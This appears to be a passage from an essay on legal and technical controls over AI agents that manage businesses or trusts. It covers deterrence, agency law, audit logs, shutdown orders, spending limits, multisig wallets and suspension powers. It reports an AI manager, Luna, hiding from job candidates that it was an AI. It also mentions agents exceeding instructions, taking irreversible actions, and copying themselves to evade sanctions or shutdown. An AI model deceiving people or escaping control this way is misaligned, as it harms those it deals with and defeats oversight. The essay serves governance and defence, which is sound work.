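Andon Labs has since launched Pion, a platform on which a human sets the strategy and a coordinating agent hands tasks to other models. Those models can use email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. According to Darth Sahara's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), its projects were still losing money in September.

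### Something to lose

An AI agent has no house or liberty to lose but, as in the A-corp proposal, it might be penalized through its dependence on money and computing power. Leibo and colleagues suggest that authorities could restrict an agent's access to communication networks, make it pay for its own computing, or require it to use a bank account that deactivates when empty. They compare this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let a slave trade with and that capped the owner's liability. The modern equivalent would be registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent might do. They also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that the threat of losing property could deter AI systems that have property rights.

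Threatening an agent's resources deters it only if the threat changes what it decides. A human director worries about losing a house without being told to. An agent told to maximize profit may treat a fine as a business cost, or may not take it into account. Luna failed to apply a policy it had written itself, and an agent could likewise fail to act on a warning about a penalty.

Making an agent pay for its computing also penalizes a lack of money rather than waste. On Mona's worst days, that rule would have drained the café's funds without a court's involvement. But the translation business could waste $150,000 and still earn enough to pay for its servers.

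When an entity exists for a purpose, a fine paid from its assets also leaves less money for that purpose. Suppose the translation business is a trust that serves small museums, and a court fines it $50,000 for the misspending. The fund falls from $250,000 to $200,000, so the museums are harmed first by the misspending and then by the fine.

An agent might also escape the penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to carry on a business while leaving its liabilities behind. They propose discouraging agents from changing identity, for example by attaching a deposit to each agent's registered identity and recording which agent created which. A copy could then inherit its creator's bad record.

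Some sanctions don't rely on deterrence. A court can have a faulty agent taken out of service, and a developer can use the failure to correct the model. Correction is harder when one company built the model, another adapted it and a third supplied the data, because it may be unclear which of them should fix the fault. Enforcers can therefore rely more on replacing the agent than on trying to deter it. The threat of personal liability still works on trustees, directors and founders if they are alive and the governing document hasn't excused them from liability.

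### Knowledge and disloyalty

The American Law Institute's summary of agency law defines agency as a relationship between two persons (quoted in Desai and Riedl 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). An AI agent is not a person, so it isn't an agent in this sense. Courts can still treat what it does as the act of whoever deployed it, as a Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. This is usually enough to bind the deployer to a contract, but a claim over misspent money may depend on what somebody knew or intended.

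Suppose the trust has a clause like the one in *Armitage v Nurse*, which excuses the trustee from liability for everything except the trustee's own actual fraud. The AI agent then wastes $150,000 without the human trustee's knowledge. Probably no person has been dishonest, so the clause could protect the trustee from almost anything the agent does. A trustee who knew the agent was unreliable and didn't care might lose that protection. A founder can avoid this by stating in the trust document that the agent's acts and knowledge count as the trustee's own, much as Delaware's draft bill presumes that an AIC knows what its agent knows.

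Knowledge may also be spread across several programs. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' system as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. The procurement agent might receive a warning about a seller, and the lead agent might then approve the payment without having seen it. It is simpler to treat the company as knowing everything its software received.

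The concept of disloyalty is harder to apply to an AI manager. A disloyal human manager typically takes money or favors a friend. Software has no personal bank account, but it can favor someone else's interests. For example, an agent might buy overpriced data from an affiliate of its developer because its training made it prefer that company's products. The entity would lose money much as it would if a manager had taken a bribe, even though nobody inside it had. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no counterpart to the legal duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build these duties into training.

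Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to software. Instead, they treat it as a list of harms to prevent, partly through engineering. An AI agent usually acts through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, and whoever runs the receiving program can refuse them. A bank that blocks every payment above $5,000, for example, doesn't need to deter the agent from attempting one. Desai and Riedl conclude that existing legal and technical controls, with continued improvements in training, can be enough.

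Leibo and colleagues doubt that the law can always hold a human owner responsible for an AI agent. An owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and some agents will have no owner that anyone can find. Leibo and colleagues would give such an agent legal obligations of its own and let courts sanction it directly. Kolt also thinks it is difficult to hold a founder liable for an autonomous agent. Kolt favors designing AI systems to follow the law, and points out that an agent's conduct can comply with the law or break it whatever the agent's legal status.

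*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a good answer to owners who say they could not have foreseen what their AI agent did. Negligence law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it would happen. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. Blycha and colleagues therefore argue that a responsible director could not deploy such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. Courts may soon consider a related question about developers, because California sued the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

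This argument works only if there is a living deployer, and an abandoned entity may not have one. Giving the agent its own duties wouldn't create a claimant either. If a statute required the agent to spend the trust's money only on translation, someone would still have to notice the $150,000 and have standing to complain.

### What a log leaves out

An enforcer with full access to an agent's logs could see its instructions, its messages, the tools it used and every payment it made. Most human managers leave far less of a record. The enforcer could, for example, quickly find the invoice behind a $150,000 entry marked "language data".

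The log would also show that the agent used valid credentials. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. So the enforcer would have to compare the payment with the trust's terms.

Explaining a decision is harder. Luna had lost track of a written attendance policy, but someone reading Luna's records would have found the policy, then months of lateness without a dismissal, and might reasonably have concluded that Luna was a lenient manager. The records of the decisions would not necessarily mention a rule that played no part in them.

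Omissions are also easy to miss. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell some job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. A transcript of such an interview would show only that the subject never came up. An enforcer who skimmed Mona's emails to the regulators might mistakenly think that the two employees had written them.

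Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which helps, but the text can leave out things that influenced the decision. Asking the agent afterward isn't reliable, because it generates a new explanation that may not match what caused the decision.

An enforcer can, however, run a test that is impossible with a human manager. If the enforcer suspects that the agent favors its developer's affiliate, a technician could restore the same version of the model, give it the same information and change only the seller's name. If the model bought in 90 of 100 runs when the seller was the affiliate, but in only 10 of 100 when it was an unrelated company, that would be strong evidence of favoritism. The test requires complete records and the original model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the enforcer may never learn why the agent made the purchase.

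### Stopping the agent and recovering the money

A human manager who ignores a court order risks a fine or prison for contempt. A judge can't threaten software this way, so the order has to go to someone who can carry it out, such as the hosting company, the bank or whoever has the administrator's password.

How well this works depends heavily on where the money is. A bank keeps its own record of each account, so a court can order it to freeze the money and take instructions from a receiver, whatever the agent does. A blockchain has no equivalent official. It accepts any payment signed with the right cryptographic key, which is in effect a very long secret number. Some secure hardware prevents even the hosting company from reading a key stored inside it. If the agent has the only copy, switching off the server stops the spending but may leave the money permanently out of reach. (The issuers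 of some stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, which gives a court someone to address.)

A founder can reduce this risk with a wallet that needs two signatures out of three. The agent could hold one key, and two independent humans could each hold one of the others.

| | Bank account | Wallet with one key, held by the agent | Wallet needing two of three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a payment | The bank | Usually nobody | The two humans, if both refuse to sign |
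| What happens to the money if the agent stops | A new manager can use it once the bank agrees | It may be lost | The two humans can move it |
| What a copy of the agent can do | Spend until the bank cancels its access | Spend everything | Nothing without a human's signature |
| How a successor takes control | The bank changes the authorized user | Someone must extract the key | The two humans transfer the money to a new wallet |

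An AI manager's speed makes control of the money more important. An agent could send fifteen payments of $10,000 in less than a minute, while a trustee in Cayman has 30 days just to tell the court that the enforcer's post is empty. Blycha and colleagues complain that courts answer questions about AI agents slowly and after the event. A court can order repayment, but only a limit applied before payment can keep the money in the account.

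An order to shut down an AI agent is weaker if the agent can be copied, because another copy may be running elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that AI models may soon be able to replicate without access to a data center. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the few companies that train the most expensive models could refuse to serve sanctioned agents. This would work less well for models that anyone can download, since they run without their developer's permission. But copying the software doesn't copy the money in a bank account, so a bank can protect that money from every copy by canceling the agent's access.

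### Powers to put in the governing document

A founder who wants an enforcer to be effective against an AI manager should write technical powers into the trust document, constitution or operating agreement. The bank and the hosting company also have to agree in their own contracts to honor those powers, because a trust document doesn't ordinarily bind them.

The enforcer needs read access to the bank records, the agent's logs and its stored memory. The bank and the hosting company should provide this access directly, since an agent that supplies its own records could leave something out. The hosting company should keep a copy of the logs that the agent can't alter, and the entity should pay for a technician to examine them.

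The bank should enforce a spending limit. If the limit covers all the entity's accounts, the most the agent can spend before anyone intervenes is:

daily limit × (days between checks + days needed to stop the agent).

With a limit of $5,000 a day, weekly checks and three days to act, the maximum loss is $50,000. If the enforcer checks only every 30 days, it rises to $165,000, which is more than the translation business lost. The limit is useful only if the agent can't change it, so any increase should need human approval.

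Large payments and payments to new recipients should require a second signature from a human. The signer should see the invoice and the agent's reasons, because someone who approves every request in a few seconds adds little protection. It is better if the signer isn't the enforcer, because a person who approved a payment is unlikely to sue over it, as with the enforcer who directed the trustee in *AA v JTC*.

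The enforcer should be able to suspend the agent on reasonable suspicion, without first proving a breach. The switch for suspending it has to be outside the agent's software. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine any agent that tries to leave it. A suspension could seriously harm a healthy business, so the document might end it after 14 days unless a court or a second named person agrees to extend it.

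The document should name a successor manager and a backup in case the successor dies or refuses the job. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice, because it might repeat the mistake. The successor needs the passwords, a list of unpaid bills and authority to use the bank account from the first day of a suspension. Once a year, the enforcer could switch the agent off for a day and have the successor pay a supplier. This test would reveal an expired password or a missing bank authorization while there was still time to fix it.
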